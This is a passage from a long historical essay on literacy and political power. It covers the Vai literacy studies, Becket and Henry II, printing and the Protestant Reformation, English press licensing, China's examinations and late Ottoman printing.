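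The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of north-western Liberia to test the claim about reasoning. In most places people learn to read at school, which makes it hard to tell whether reading or schooling has changed them. The Vai had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier, and they learned it outside school, usually from a friend or relative. *Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) estimates that 20 to 25 percent of Vai men could use the script. Other Vai had learned English at school, or had learned some Arabic, mostly to read the Qur'an.

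Scribner and Cole gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. The tests included sorting tasks and verbal reasoning problems, which earlier psychologists had thought especially likely to reflect experience with written language. People with more years of school did better, but those who could read Vai did no better than those who could not read at all.

Scribner and Cole then looked at what the Vai used their script for. Mostly they wrote letters and kept lists, such as who had given what at a funeral, so the researchers designed tests that drew on the same skills. In one, people learned a simple board game and then explained it to someone who did not know it, first in person and then by dictating a letter. Readers of Vai gave far more of the information a player would need. In another test, people listened to sentences broken into separate syllables. The most practised readers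 understood these best, probably because Vai writing has no gaps between words and a reader has to piece the syllables together. They had no advantage when the speaker paused between whole words.

The Vai who could read had chosen to learn, so they may already have differed from their neighbours. Scribner and Cole also expected literacy to have broader effects in societies that put it to more uses. An Egyptian scribe may well have reasoned differently from a farmer, but the Liberian results suggest that much of the difference would have come from his years at school.

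The study measured thinking, not power, although Scribner and Cole mention that literate Vai had high status. *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a later history by the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition, adds that no traditional Vai occupation required literacy. Nor did the Vai script prepare people for jobs in government or modern business.

The British anthropologist Brian Street generalized from findings like these. Street (2003) contrasts an "autonomous" model, which treats literacy as a technical skill with effects of its own, with his "ideological" model, which treats it as a social practice. He argues that its effects depend on what people in a particular place use it for and whose purposes it serves. In the 1970s, Street worked in a village in north-eastern Iran where some men who had learned to read at the Qur'anic school adapted that skill to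 keeping accounts and labelling crates in the fruit trade. They could do this partly because they already had standing in the village.

Ungureanu (2013), in *On Goody, his critics, and beyond*, recounts that Goody ignored his critics for years and that few anthropologists took up his reply when it came in 2000. He had already softened his original claim by then. In 1968 he said that "implications" would have been a better word than "consequences" in the title of his essay with Watt. In 1986 he wrote that he wanted to shift "some of the weight" that scholars had placed on production to communication, without confining himself to either material or ideological causes. But in 2000 he still called full writing systems "a major breakthrough", because people could use them to express nearly anything they could say.

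Goody also used the idea of restricted literacy to explain why writing had not transformed places such as India and China. He thought older forms of social organisation had held it back. That may be true, but it makes his theory hard to refute, because whenever writing changes a society little, one can say that something prevented it from changing more.

The two sides probably disagreed less than they seemed to. Maurice Bloch, one of Goody's critics, wrote in *Literacy. A reply to John Postill* (2003) that everyone agreed literacy could be involved in great social changes, help people store information and become a means of social distinction. According to Ungureanu, Bloch objected to treating writing systems, rather than the people who use them, as causes. He seems to be right about political power, since a tax register affected a farmer only when someone who could punish him acted on it.

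### When a literate group had power of its own

Some literate groups did defy rulers, and Weber's remarks about officials suggest that such a group had to be hard to replace and its members had to act together. A king can easily dismiss an uncooperative official if others are waiting for promotion. A ruler who cannot judge expert advice can also set one expert to check another, and Weber thought that royal councils existed partly for this purpose.

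Literate groups also needed income or courts outside the ruler's control, since only officials with their own property could risk losing their posts. Other people had to accept their authority too. Weber observed that officials could permanently block a monarch only if they belonged to a class whose support he believed he needed. Because Weber was writing about officials, these conditions may not hold for priests or slaves. The secretaries of Roman emperors and a churchman who defied an English king are reasonable test cases.

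Thomas Becket served both the English crown and the church. As chancellor to Henry II from 1155, he ran the king's writing office and helped him tax the church to pay for a war in southern France. In 1162 Henry had him made archbishop of Canterbury, expecting him to remain useful. Becket resigned as chancellor and began to oppose Henry. His literacy had not changed, but he now held an office that Henry could not simply take back.

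Henry II and Thomas Becket quarrelled mainly over clergymen who committed crimes. In 1164 Henry demanded that the royal courts punish these men as laymen once a church court had convicted them and stripped them of their orders. Becket objected that this punished a man twice for the same offence. Henry also wanted to stop the clergy from appealing to the pope or leaving the country without his permission. Becket agreed to these terms and then withdrew his consent. Henry put him on trial, partly over money he had handled as chancellor, and Becket fled to France.

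Falling out with the king would have ended an ordinary royal clerk's career. Henry II took the revenues of Canterbury and expelled Archbishop Thomas Becket's relatives from England, but French monasteries and the king of France supported Becket for six years. Henry could not dismiss him because only the pope could. While in exile, Becket excommunicated several of the king's advisers.

Becket had much less success uniting the clergy. Several English bishops opposed him, led by Gilbert Foliot of London. In 1170 Henry had the archbishop of York crown his eldest son, though this was traditionally the right of the archbishop of Canterbury. Becket punished the bishops who had taken part. Henry was furious when he heard, and four of his knights went to Canterbury and killed Becket in the cathedral.

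The murder horrified people across Europe. Pilgrims soon reported miracles at the tomb, and the pope made Becket a saint in 1173. Henry agreed to allow appeals to Rome. In 1174, while his sons were in revolt against him, he walked barefoot into Canterbury and let the monks whip him. Two years later he conceded that royal courts would not punish clergymen for most crimes, the privilege that saved Ben Jonson in 1598.

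Henry still had much control over who became a bishop. In 1173 he reportedly ordered the electors at Winchester to hold a free election but forbade them to choose anyone except his clerk Richard of Ilchester, whom Becket had excommunicated. They elected Richard. The church had won the dispute over its courts, where it had its own institution and many people believed in its authority. It won even though the bishops were divided, so unity may matter less than the other conditions. But Becket achieved much more through his death than he had as archbishop, and Henry might well have held out without the murder.

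Roman slave secretaries met hardly any of the conditions. They wrote letters, kept accounts and looked after archives for wealthy Romans. Tiro, who took Cicero's dictation and managed his papers, won Cicero's affection and his own freedom. But according to the biographer Suetonius, the emperor Augustus broke the legs of his secretary Thallus for selling the contents of a letter. In law, anything a slave possessed belonged to his master. Literacy raised a slave's price, and if he became troublesome his master could buy or train another.

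The best evidence against this picture comes from the reign of Claudius (41–54 CE), who relied on freed slaves to run his offices. Narcissus handled his letters and Pallas his accounts, and both became enormously rich. In 48 Narcissus arranged the execution of the emperor's wife, Messalina, and the Senate later voted Pallas public honours. Both men clearly had some influence, though most of what historians know about them comes from upper-class writers who despised them and may have exaggerated it.

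But their influence depended on Claudius. Narcissus and Pallas backed rival candidates when he needed a new wife. In 43, when soldiers refused to sail for Britain, Claudius sent Narcissus to address them. They shouted him down with the cry of the Saturnalia, the festival at which slaves played at being masters. Soon after Claudius died, Agrippina, the mother of the new emperor, Nero, drove Narcissus to suicide. Nero dismissed Pallas the following year. Later emperors increasingly gave the same posts to freeborn men of high rank, and the work on letters and accounts continued as before.

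Having a skill is therefore different from commanding the people who have it. Tiro could write a letter, but Cicero decided whom to write to and what to ask for. Justin could not write at all, yet his clerks' letters carried his orders. Becket's education made him useful to a king, but as archbishop he had clerks, courts and revenues of his own. Where an AI model takes the scribe's place, whoever commands the model holds the corresponding power. Commanders who cannot judge the work may still be misled, as Justin perhaps was by Proclus, though Justin could have dismissed Proclus and not the other way round.

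## How printing and competition weakened clerical control in Europe

In 1500 the Catholic Church still had its own courts and revenues, and its priests still said Mass in Latin. By 1560 the governments of England, Scotland, Scandinavia and much of Germany had rejected the pope's authority. Historians usually credit printing with a large part in this change. Printing made books cheap, and firms in about two hundred towns competed to sell them. As more books appeared in the languages people spoke, critics of the clergy reached readers who knew no Latin. Town councils and princes, many of whom had their own quarrels with the church, could then break with Rome without losing their subjects' support.

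### Cheaper copies

Johannes Gutenberg and his partners began printing with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. A scribe had to write out every copy by hand, but a printer could set a page in type once and print hundreds of sheets from it. In Italy in the 1480s, a good scribe could charge one florin to copy twenty pages, while one press spent three florins setting twenty pages of Plato in type and printed almost a thousand copies from them (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017, *New Media and Market Structure*). The printer also had to pay for paper and labor, so the saving was smaller than these figures suggest, but it was still very large.

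The size of the fall in book prices is less certain. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) cites estimates that prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, and much more slowly after that. In one series for England, prices then stayed at about a third of their old level until the late 1700s. But Dittmar and Seabold later assembled their own price data and reported on a London School of Economics blog that prices had fallen by 2.4 percent a year for over a century, or 1.7 percent after adjusting for content and format. Over a hundred years, those rates would reduce prices by about 91 and 82 percent. On any of these estimates, a lawyer or prosperous craftsman in 1550 could own books that his great-grandfather could not have afforded.

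Our World in Data quotes an estimate by the economic historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden that western Europe produced some 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts of the fourteenth century. Nobody counted manuscripts at the time, so the two historians had to correct for regions and periods with poor records. Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century* reports that they regard their estimates as conservative.

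Estimates of how many books early printers produced are rough. In *What is an Incunabulum?*, the economist Johan Fourie shows how fast the trade grew by comparing about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years of printing with almost 200 million in the next century. Some historians put the first fifty years at only 8 million. The British Library's catalogue lists nearly 28,000 editions from before 1501, so the two estimates for the first fifty years imply average print runs of roughly 700 and 300 copies. Too few records of print runs survive to settle which is closer.

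### Printers in competition

Gutenberg tried to keep his process secret. When one of his early partners died, he sent a servant to the man's house to take a press apart before the heirs could get it. The hardest part was casting the type, which needed a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and the first known published instructions date from 1540. But apprentices, almost all of them German at first, learned the method and left to start their own firms. By 1500 printers had set up presses in 205 cities. A full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, so most printers needed a backer.

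Few authorities tried to stop printers. Printing was too new for guild rules to cover, and Dittmar notes that scribes, princes and the church did not resist it. One exception was the archbishop of Mainz, Berthold von Henneberg, who in 1485 forbade his subjects to print or sell German translations until a panel of scholars had approved them, much as Archbishop Arundel had done in England in 1409. But Berthold's order applied only in his own territory, so printers in Strasbourg or Nuremberg could ignore it.

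Books were expensive to move because they were heavy and damp ruined them. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in thirty days. So when a text sold well in one city, printers elsewhere usually printed their own edition. This made a popular text very hard to suppress, because a bishop who seized every copy in his city had no power over a printer reprinting it two days' ride away.

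Many towns had little local competition among printers. About 40 percent of cities with printing had a single firm, and only about a fifth had five or more. Printers also agreed among themselves to keep prices up or newcomers out. Dittmar and Seabold found that when another firm entered a city, book prices there fell by 25 percent.

A second firm could also change what a city's printers would publish. Town councils usually gave their official work to one printer, who would lose it if he offended them. Dittmar and Seabold report that the official printers they could identify were not among the early publishers of Martin Luther, the theologian who began the Protestant revolt. A rival without official work had less to lose and needed something to sell. In Basel, where printers had concentrated on Latin books for scholars, Adam Petri captured the local market in Luther's works. Most printers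 seem to have cared more about sales than doctrine. Johan Knappe of Erfurt published both Luther and the papal bull that condemned him. Johann Grüninger of Strasbourg, a committed Catholic, ran a firm that produced Protestant books.

### Books in German

For its first half-century, printing probably did the church more good than harm. About 72 percent of the books printed before 1501 were in Latin. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) describes the church as one of the printers' biggest early customers. It ordered service books, papal bulls and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and monasteries invited printers to work on their premises. The church also ordered indulgences in bulk. These were certificates that promised to reduce the punishment due for sins. Gutenberg was printing them by the mid-1450s.

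Printers had also published eighteen editions of the Bible in German by 1522, the first in Strasbourg in 1466, and no revolt followed. Cheap copies and a German text were evidently not enough to cause one. Luther added the argument that the clergy had no special right to say what the text meant.

In October 1517 Luther, who taught theology in the small Saxon town of Wittenberg, circulated 95 theses in Latin against the sale of indulgences. Printers in several cities published them within months, and he soon began to write in German for laypeople. In 1520 he argued that all baptised Christians were priests and that laymen could judge questions of faith from scripture. According to Rubin, about 300,000 copies of his writings had sold by the end of that year. His German New Testament appeared in September 1522, and the edition of about 3,000 copies sold out by December.

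Most Germans could not read any of this. But many of the pamphlets were only about eight pages long, which made them cheap and easy to hide, and their writers meant them to be read aloud in public. Sellers called out the titles in the street, and people who could not follow the words could look at woodcuts mocking the pope. Perhaps most importantly, pamphlets reached priests and schoolmasters, who repeated the arguments from the pulpit to people who would never buy one.

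Luther's opponents had the same presses, but many of them disliked arguing about theology in front of laypeople, and those who did write often chose Latin. The historian Mark Edwards counted about five printings of Luther's works in German between 1518 and 1544 for every one by all his Catholic opponents combined. Duke George of Saxony, who ruled Leipzig, banned Luther's books there. In 1524 the city's printers complained that they were losing their livelihoods because they could not even give away the Catholic works they had in stock. People in Leipzig who wanted Luther's books could order them from Wittenberg, about forty miles away, where the duke's cousin ruled.

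### Why towns and princes broke with the church

That cousin, Frederick the Wise, probably saved Luther's life. In 1415 the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus had gone to a church council under an emperor's promise of safety, and the council had him burned. In 1521 Emperor Charles V declared Luther an outlaw and banned his writings throughout the empire, but Frederick hid him in a castle for most of a year. Charles could not risk fighting the German princes over Luther because he needed their money and soldiers for his wars with France and the Ottomans.

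Rulers could gain a great deal by breaking with Rome. The clergy paid few taxes and answered mainly to their own courts, and the church owned a large share of the land. A prince who became Protestant could take over the monasteries and appoint the clergy himself. Most town councils were more cautious at first, but many gave way once preachers had won over the citizens. In Zürich in 1522, a printer and his workmen broke the Lenten fast by eating sausages in front of the priest Huldrych Zwingli. When the authorities arrested the printer, Zwingli defended him in a sermon and then published it. Three years later the council abolished the Mass. Of the Holy Roman Empire's 65 self-governing cities, 50 accepted the Reformation at least for a time.

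The number of presses is a poor guide to which countries left the church. By 1500 printers had worked in 56 cities in what is now Italy, 40 in Germany and only three in England. Italy had Europe's leading printing centre, Venice, but stayed Catholic because its governments and the Inquisition suppressed Protestant groups. England left the church because its king wanted to end his marriage. Bohemia is further evidence against the idea that the revolt needed printing. In the 1420s, a generation before Gutenberg, the followers of the late Jan Hus defeated several crusades with the support of Czech nobles and towns, and they won the right to their own form of communion. But they persuaded few people outside the Czech lands, and printing may explain why Luther's movement spread so much further.

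Rulers often gained the power that the clergy lost. In 1525 German peasants who had rebelled against their lords issued the *Twelve Articles*, which used Bible verses to justify their demands and went through about 25 printings in two months. Luther told the princes to crush the revolt, and they did. In 1555 a peace settlement let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory. A farmer in Saxony no longer had to obey the pope, but he had to attend the church his prince had chosen.

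### Measuring the effect of the press

Printers preferred large towns, so comparing towns with and without presses cannot by itself show what printing did. Economists have tried to get around this with an "instrument", here something that affected whether a town got a press but had no other connection to what happened there later. Dittmar used distance from Mainz. Early printers had usually learned the trade there or from someone who had, so nearby towns were more likely to have a press by 1500. Distance from Mainz did not predict how fast towns had grown before that.

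Dittmar's main finding is that cities with presses in the 1400s grew 60 percent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities, but the estimates vary widely. An ordinary comparison that controls for features such as ports and universities gives an advantage of about 21 percentage points. An estimate based on distance from Mainz gives 78 points, with a margin of error that extends almost to zero. Distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg showed no significant effect, as one would expect if Mainz mattered because of printing. But most of the advantage came from a few ports, and Dittmar found no clear effect elsewhere.

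Dittmar thinks that printed arithmetic textbooks and bookkeeping manuals helped merchants, which would explain why ports gained most. He and Seabold later found that cities that printed more of these manuals grew faster, while the total number of books made no difference once they allowed for the manuals. This growth is only indirect evidence about the clergy. Growing towns had more merchants and lawyers, whose money and education did not depend on the church, but a town could double in size and remain Catholic.

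Rubin used the same instrument, distance from Mainz, to study the spread of Protestantism. He recorded which cities in western and central Europe had a press by 1500, and which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. Before any adjustment, cities with presses were less likely to have become Protestant. When he controlled for such things as city size, the presence of a bishop and distance from Wittenberg, they were 9 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11 points more likely by 1600. He found no significant effect for 1530, when pamphlets should have mattered most. Using the instrument, he estimated that a press made a city 52 points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600.

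Rubin argues that printers settled where the church was strong because it bought so many books, which hid the effect of the press in the simpler comparison. This is plausible, but an estimate that changes from nothing to 52 percentage points with the choice of method deserves some suspicion. In the published version, Rubin (2014) claims more cautiously that a press made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

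The two studies also conflict on whether distance from Mainz predicted city growth in the sixteenth century. Rubin's method requires that distance affected religion only through printing. To rule out the possibility that cities near Mainz were more dynamic, he shows that distance did not predict growth in his sample. Dittmar's result depends on finding that distance did predict growth. They used different sets of cities, so they could both be right, but it is hard to rely fully on both.

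Cities with presses may have been unusual in other ways. *A time to print, a time to reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2019) found that towns with mechanical clocks were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. These towns may already have had skilled metalworkers or councils that liked new machines. The paper still concludes that the press helped Protestantism spread and that clocks mattered mainly because they led to presses.

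Dittmar and Seabold tested the effect of competition separately, in a paper that is still a preliminary draft. They studied 191 German-speaking cities and classified religious publications as Protestant or Catholic by the wording of their titles. This method correctly identified the religion of 86 percent of authors whose views were already known. A town eager for reform might have attracted more printers, so they looked for changes in competition unrelated to religion, and used the deaths of printers in the ten years before Luther's theses. When a master printer died, his firm usually weakened, his agreements with rivals often collapsed, and newcomers then moved in. In Venice in 1480, for example, the two largest printers formed a syndicate, which broke up within a year because both died.

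By this method, each additional firm before the Reformation led to about 134 more Protestant publications in a city between 1518 and 1554, and about 56 more Catholic ones. Both estimates are imprecise, so the difference between them is uncertain. Competition seems to have increased religious argument in general, which would have hurt the Catholic clergy more because they had faced almost no public opposition before.

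Cities that printed more Protestant works by 1521 were more likely to pass laws in the following decades that reformed worship and set up public schools. But when Dittmar and Seabold compared cities within the same region, printers' deaths no longer predicted Protestant printing well enough to show whether the printing had caused the laws. The evidence that competition spread Protestant books is therefore stronger than the evidence that those books changed how cities were governed.

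### Whether readers could trust print

Protestants credited printing with helping their cause. Luther called it "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace", and First Things' *The Typographical Reformation* quotes the English writer John Foxe in a similar spirit. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the fullest modern case for printing's importance in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Her main point was that printing made texts more accurate and uniform as well as more numerous. Scribes added mistakes every time they copied a text, so knowledge tended to decay. Printers could correct one edition's mistakes in the next, and scholars in different countries could discuss the same page of the same book. After Abraham Ortelius published his atlas in Antwerp in 1570, readers sent him corrections and new maps, which he used in later editions.

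Eisenstein argues that this permanence also helps explain the split in the church. Earlier heresies had often faded or stayed local, but Luther's case against Rome was soon in print in too many places for anyone to destroy it. Scholars could also use printed editions to compare the church's Latin Bible with the Greek and Hebrew texts and find mistakes in it.

Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early print was not especially reliable. Printers pirated each other's books, put false names on title pages and made corrections partway through a print run, so copies of the same edition differed, as surviving copies of Shakespeare's First Folio of 1623 do. Galileo published his drawings of the moon in 1610, and a Frankfurt printer issued an unauthorised edition with crude copies of them the same year. Johns argued that readers learned to trust printed books only because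 printers, booksellers and authors worked for generations to make them trustworthy, using reputation, trade rules and sometimes the threat of punishment.

Luther's experience supports Johns. Luther complained that careless printers had changed his words until he hardly recognised them, and in 1524 he began to mark authorised editions with a lamb and a rose to help buyers identify them. But a pamphlet full of misprints could still turn someone against indulgences. Rubin similarly argues, in discussing Johns's work, that the speed of copying was what mattered for the Reformation. Johns seems to be right about science and scholarship, where a wrong number could ruin an argument, but accuracy probably mattered much less than the number of copies in the pamphlet war of the 1520s.

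The two historians debated the question again in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. Johns accepted there had been a revolution but thought people had brought it about by deciding how to use print. Goody's critics had made a similar argument about writing.

### Press licensing in England

England's printers were easier to control than Germany's because there were fewer of them and they all lived under one government. When William Tyndale sought support in the 1520s for translating the New Testament, the bishop of London refused. Tyndale had his translation printed in Germany in 1526, and merchants smuggled copies into England among their goods. The bishop bought as many as he could and burned them. According to a chronicler of the time, Tyndale was delighted because the money paid for a better edition.

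Henry VIII broke with the pope in 1534 and four years later ordered every parish to provide an English Bible. He soon regretted how freely people discussed it, and an act of 1543 banned labourers, apprentices and most women from reading it. Noblewomen and gentlewomen could still read it in private. Parliament repealed the act in 1547, after Henry died, but the crown continued to decide what its subjects could print.

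In 1557 Queen Mary of England, a Catholic, gave a charter to the Stationers' Company, the guild of London printers and booksellers. With few exceptions, only its members could print, and its officers could search workshops and destroy illegal books. A member who entered a title in the company's register had the sole right to publish it. The company therefore had a commercial reason to hunt down unauthorised presses, which gave the government enforcement it did not have to pay for. Elizabeth I, a Protestant, kept the arrangement. A decree of 1586 confined printing to London, Oxford and Cambridge. It also made the archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London responsible for approving books, so control of reading remained with the clergy, who were now Protestant.

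The system collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court that enforced it. Printers published fewer than 900 titles in 1640 and about 4,000 in 1642, as the civil war began. Parliament also disliked what was being printed, and restored licensing in 1643. The poet John Milton attacked the decision in *Areopagitica* (1644), which he published without a licence, but he persuaded hardly anyone in power. After the monarchy returned, the Licensing Act of 1662 again limited the number of master printers to twenty. Bishops approved books on religion, judges approved law books, and the secretaries of state approved history and politics. Many printers broke the rules, and illegal pamphlets were easy to find.

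Parliament had to keep renewing the act, and in 1695 the House of Commons refused. The philosopher John Locke had sent a friend in the Commons a list of objections, several of them about money. He complained that the Stationers' monopoly on ancient authors made good editions expensive and kept better foreign ones out. When the House of Lords tried to save the act, the Commons replied with eighteen reasons against it. They objected to the company's monopoly, the licensers' fees and the trouble the act caused at the custom house, but said nothing about a general right to publish. Members planned to replace the act, but the session ended before they could pass a new bill. Later attempts also failed, partly because neither main party wanted the other to choose the licensers.

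Printing spread quickly once the limits ended. Bristol had a press within months, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702. The government could still prosecute authors and printers for sedition or blasphemy after publication, and from 1712 it taxed newspapers. But an English author no longer needed a bishop's permission to publish a book about religion. Resentment of a commercial monopoly did more to end that requirement than any argument for free expression.

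### How slowly reading spread

Most Europeans could not read when printing began to weaken clerical control, and many still could not when that process ended. The historian David Cressy estimated English literacy from the share of people who signed documents with their names instead of a mark. By this measure, about 10 percent of men and 1 percent of women were literate in 1500. By the early 1640s, about 30 percent of men could sign. In the 1750s, three centuries after Gutenberg, roughly 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women could sign, and it took until about 1900 for nearly everyone to do so. Schools taught reading before writing, so more people could probably read than these figures suggest, though nobody knows how many more.

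France was slower. About 29 percent of men and 14 percent of women signed their marriage records in the late 1680s, and 47 percent of men and 27 percent of women did a century later. For western Europe as a whole, Buringh and van Zanden estimated literacy at 12 percent in the late fifteenth century, 18 percent in the sixteenth, 25 percent in the seventeenth and 31 percent in the eighteenth.

Their figures cannot show that printing caused the increase. As Baselight's *Charting The “Rise Of The West”* explains, they estimated literacy from the number of books per person. They assumed that people bought 1.4 percent more books for every 1 percent fall in price, and attributed the rest of the growth in sales to new readers. This method will normally find that literacy has risen if books become common.

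Printing made books cheaper, but it also increased the advantage of at least one highly educated group, university professors. Before printing reached Italy, the median professor there earned about as much as a skilled worker. Dittmar and Seabold found that professors' salaries rose sharply afterwards, especially in subjects such as medicine and astronomy. They suggest that printing gave scholars a larger audience and a new way to build a reputation, so universities and governments had to compete for them.

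Mass reading did not always weaken the clergy. Protestant towns opened many schools that taught in German, but ministers often supervised them, and children learned to read from the catechism. In Sweden, a church law of 1686 required everyone to learn to read. Pastors went from house to house to test their parishioners, and could refuse communion or marriage to those who failed. By the middle of the eighteenth century most Swedes could read a religious text, though far fewer could write, and the Lutheran clergy still controlled what most people read.

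## Why some elites survived printing, simple scripts and schooling

Sweden's clergy kept their authority although many people could read. China's scholar-officials did the same for centuries, in a country with plenty of cheap printed books. Korean officials stayed in power after the introduction of an alphabet that a beginner could learn in days, and Ottoman religious scholars found work in printing when it finally arrived. In the nineteenth century, many undemocratic governments deliberately taught the poor to read.

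### Printing and the examinations in China

The oldest dated printed book is a Buddhist text that a Chinese printer finished in 868, almost six centuries before Gutenberg began printing. Chinese printers carved a whole page in relief on a wooden block, inked it and rubbed off copies by hand. This took no press or metal type, so a few craftsmen could set up almost anywhere. They could keep the blocks and print another fifty copies on request, so they did not have to guess how many they would sell. Books became cheap only slowly, and printed copies probably did not outnumber handwritten ones until the sixteenth century. But the Jesuit missionary Matteo Ricci, who lived in China from 1582 to 1610, remarked on how many books there were and how little they cost.

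Commercial printers competed for these buyers, and a good part of their trade was in examination aids, including the set texts with the approved commentary and collections of model essays by men who had passed. They also sold novels, almanacs and medical handbooks. The historian Evelyn Rawski estimated in *Education and Popular Literacy in Ch'ing China* (1979) that 30 to 45 percent of men and 2 to 10 percent of women could read to some extent in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Some historians think that is too high, but China clearly had many millions of readers who held no office.

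Printers published critics of the official learning too. Li Zhi, a retired official, mocked his fellow scholars as hypocrites and denied that Confucius should decide what was right for everyone. He called one of his collections *A Book to Burn* (1590). In 1602 the emperor ordered his arrest and the burning of his books, and Li killed himself in prison. Printers went on publishing his books, and the authorities, like those in Germany, could not stop them. Unlike Luther, whom a prince hid, Li had no refuge beyond the emperor's rule.

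Most ambitious men who could read had good reason not to oppose China's imperial government. *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2015) reports that at least two million men registered for each round of the entry-level examination, competing for about 30,000 places. Almost any man could take it as often as he liked. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of households owned enough land to support a candidate, although that estimate comes from a single region. A rich merchant who wanted influence for his family could hire a tutor for his son, and he had little to gain from paying someone to attack the classics.

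Some of the men who failed did turn against the system. Hong Xiuquan failed the entry-level examination four times. On one trip to Guangzhou to sit it, in about 1836, a missionary gave him a printed Christian tract. He later decided that he was the younger brother of Jesus and led the Taiping Rebellion (1850–1864), in which at least 20 million people died. His followers held Nanjing for eleven years. Cheap print had helped turn a failed candidate into the leader of a revolt far larger than the German peasants' war of 1525. Yet men who had passed the examinations raised many of the troops that defeated him, and the government encouraged contributions to the fight by adding examination places.

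The Qing government abolished the examinations at every level on 2 September 1905, less than six and a half years before the last emperor gave up the throne. Reformers had complained for years that candidates memorised the classics and learned no science or engineering, and in 1904 the court had agreed to phase the system out over ten years. Then Japan defeated Russia, and the officials who proposed immediate abolition credited Japan's primary schools with the victory.

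Bai and Jia investigated whether abolishing the examinations helped to cause the revolution. The government had given each of 262 prefectures, the districts below the provinces, a quota of passes in the entry-level examination. It set the quotas in rough steps and rarely revised them, so a man's chances depended a good deal on where he lived. If abolition turned would-be candidates into rebels, prefectures with more places per head should have produced more rebels afterwards, because people there had lost more. Bai and Jia traced the home prefectures of 1,277 people who joined the main revolutionary groups between 1900 and 1906.

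After abolition, an increase of one standard deviation in places per head (on a log scale) raised a prefecture's chance of producing any recorded revolutionaries in a given year by 7.7 percentage points, against an average of 16 percent. Places per head had made no significant difference before. Prefectures with more places were also about 5 percentage points more likely to rise up early in the 1911 revolution, against an average of 15 percent.

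The timing is less clear than these results suggest. Sun Yat-sen and his allies founded the largest revolutionary group only weeks before abolition, and it supplied most of that year's recruits. Bai and Jia found that quotas did not predict who joined it in July and August but did predict who joined later. This is some evidence that abolition mattered, though two months is a short baseline. They also found no link between quotas and the anti-foreign Boxer Rebellion around 1900, but this is weak evidence that these prefectures were not simply more rebellious, because most Boxers were landless peasants who had never had much hope of passing an examination. The records for Guangdong province provide a better check because they go back to 1894. There, the end of the examinations pushed counties with high quotas towards revolution, whereas the defeat by Japan in 1895 and the failed reforms of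 1898 had not.

Nobody recorded how many of the revolutionaries had been preparing for the examinations. Still, the published version of *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2016) concludes that abolishing the examinations mainly hurt people who had hoped to join the elite. Families already in the elite could send their sons to study abroad, and the government gave returning students titles modelled on the old degrees. If Bai and Jia are right, the examinations had protected China's rulers by giving outsiders some hope of joining them, and widespread reading did the rulers limited harm while that hope lasted.

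### Late printing in the Ottoman Empire

Ottoman sultans had much less cheap print to worry about, because their Muslim subjects printed hardly anything for nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal set up a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians followed in the 1560s. But the first press to print Turkish in Arabic letters, the script Muslims then used, published its first book in 1729. Its owner, İbrahim Müteferrika, was a convert to Islam. According to Sabev (2019), the press was a private business that the authorities supported but did not start.

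Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, argue that the Ottoman sultans held printing back because it threatened the religious scholars who persuaded Muslims to pay their taxes. These scholars preached in the sultan's name and taught that he had a right to rule. In the sixteenth century the chief jurist Ebu's-su'ud decided that a tithe, nominally a tenth of the harvest, could lawfully be as much as half. The scholars had authority partly because students learned religious texts aloud from a teacher, who judged whether they had understood. With printed books, people could have studied without a teacher.

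The argument rests on a simple model. A ruler's revenue is what the economy produces multiplied by the share he can collect. Let θ stand for output, where 1 is output without printing and higher values represent more productive uses of the press. The share he can collect varies with e^(γθ), so his revenue is proportional to

θ × e^(γθ)

γ is negative if printing weakens the people who legitimize the ruler. When γ is negative, revenue peaks at θ = −1/γ, so if γ is −0.5, it peaks when θ is 2. The ruler then allows uses of the press that raise output to as much as double its old level and forbids any that would raise it further. If γ is below −1, every use of the press reduces his revenue, so he bans it. If γ is positive or only slightly negative, he allows everything.

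Coşgel and colleagues use the same model to explain why the Ottomans adopted firearms within decades. Guns won territory and made it easier to collect taxes by force, so they increased both output and the sultan's share. European kings could tolerate printing because they already depended less on the church for their legitimacy. By this account, the sultans relented on printing in the eighteenth century because they had come to rely more on provincial notables and the religious establishment had lost respect. Five families had supplied 12 of the 42 chief jurists in the seventeenth century.

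The theory accounts for how the sultans treated both guns and books, but nobody has measured γ. Coşgel and colleagues rely largely on the sultans' treatment of printing to infer that it was a threat, but that treatment is also what they are trying to explain. The theory also requires that the sultans restricted printing, and there is some doubt about that.

Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, could confirm only two sultans' decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered that nobody stop European merchants from selling Arabic books in the empire, and in 1727 Ahmed III authorised Müteferrika to print. Many histories nevertheless report that Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. As Blair's 2023 tribute to Schwartz explains, Schwartz traced this story to a French book of 1584 by André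 Thevet, a traveller who knew no Arabic and offered no evidence. Count Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner and spoke their language, wrote in the late seventeenth century that the Turks did not print but that nobody prohibited it.

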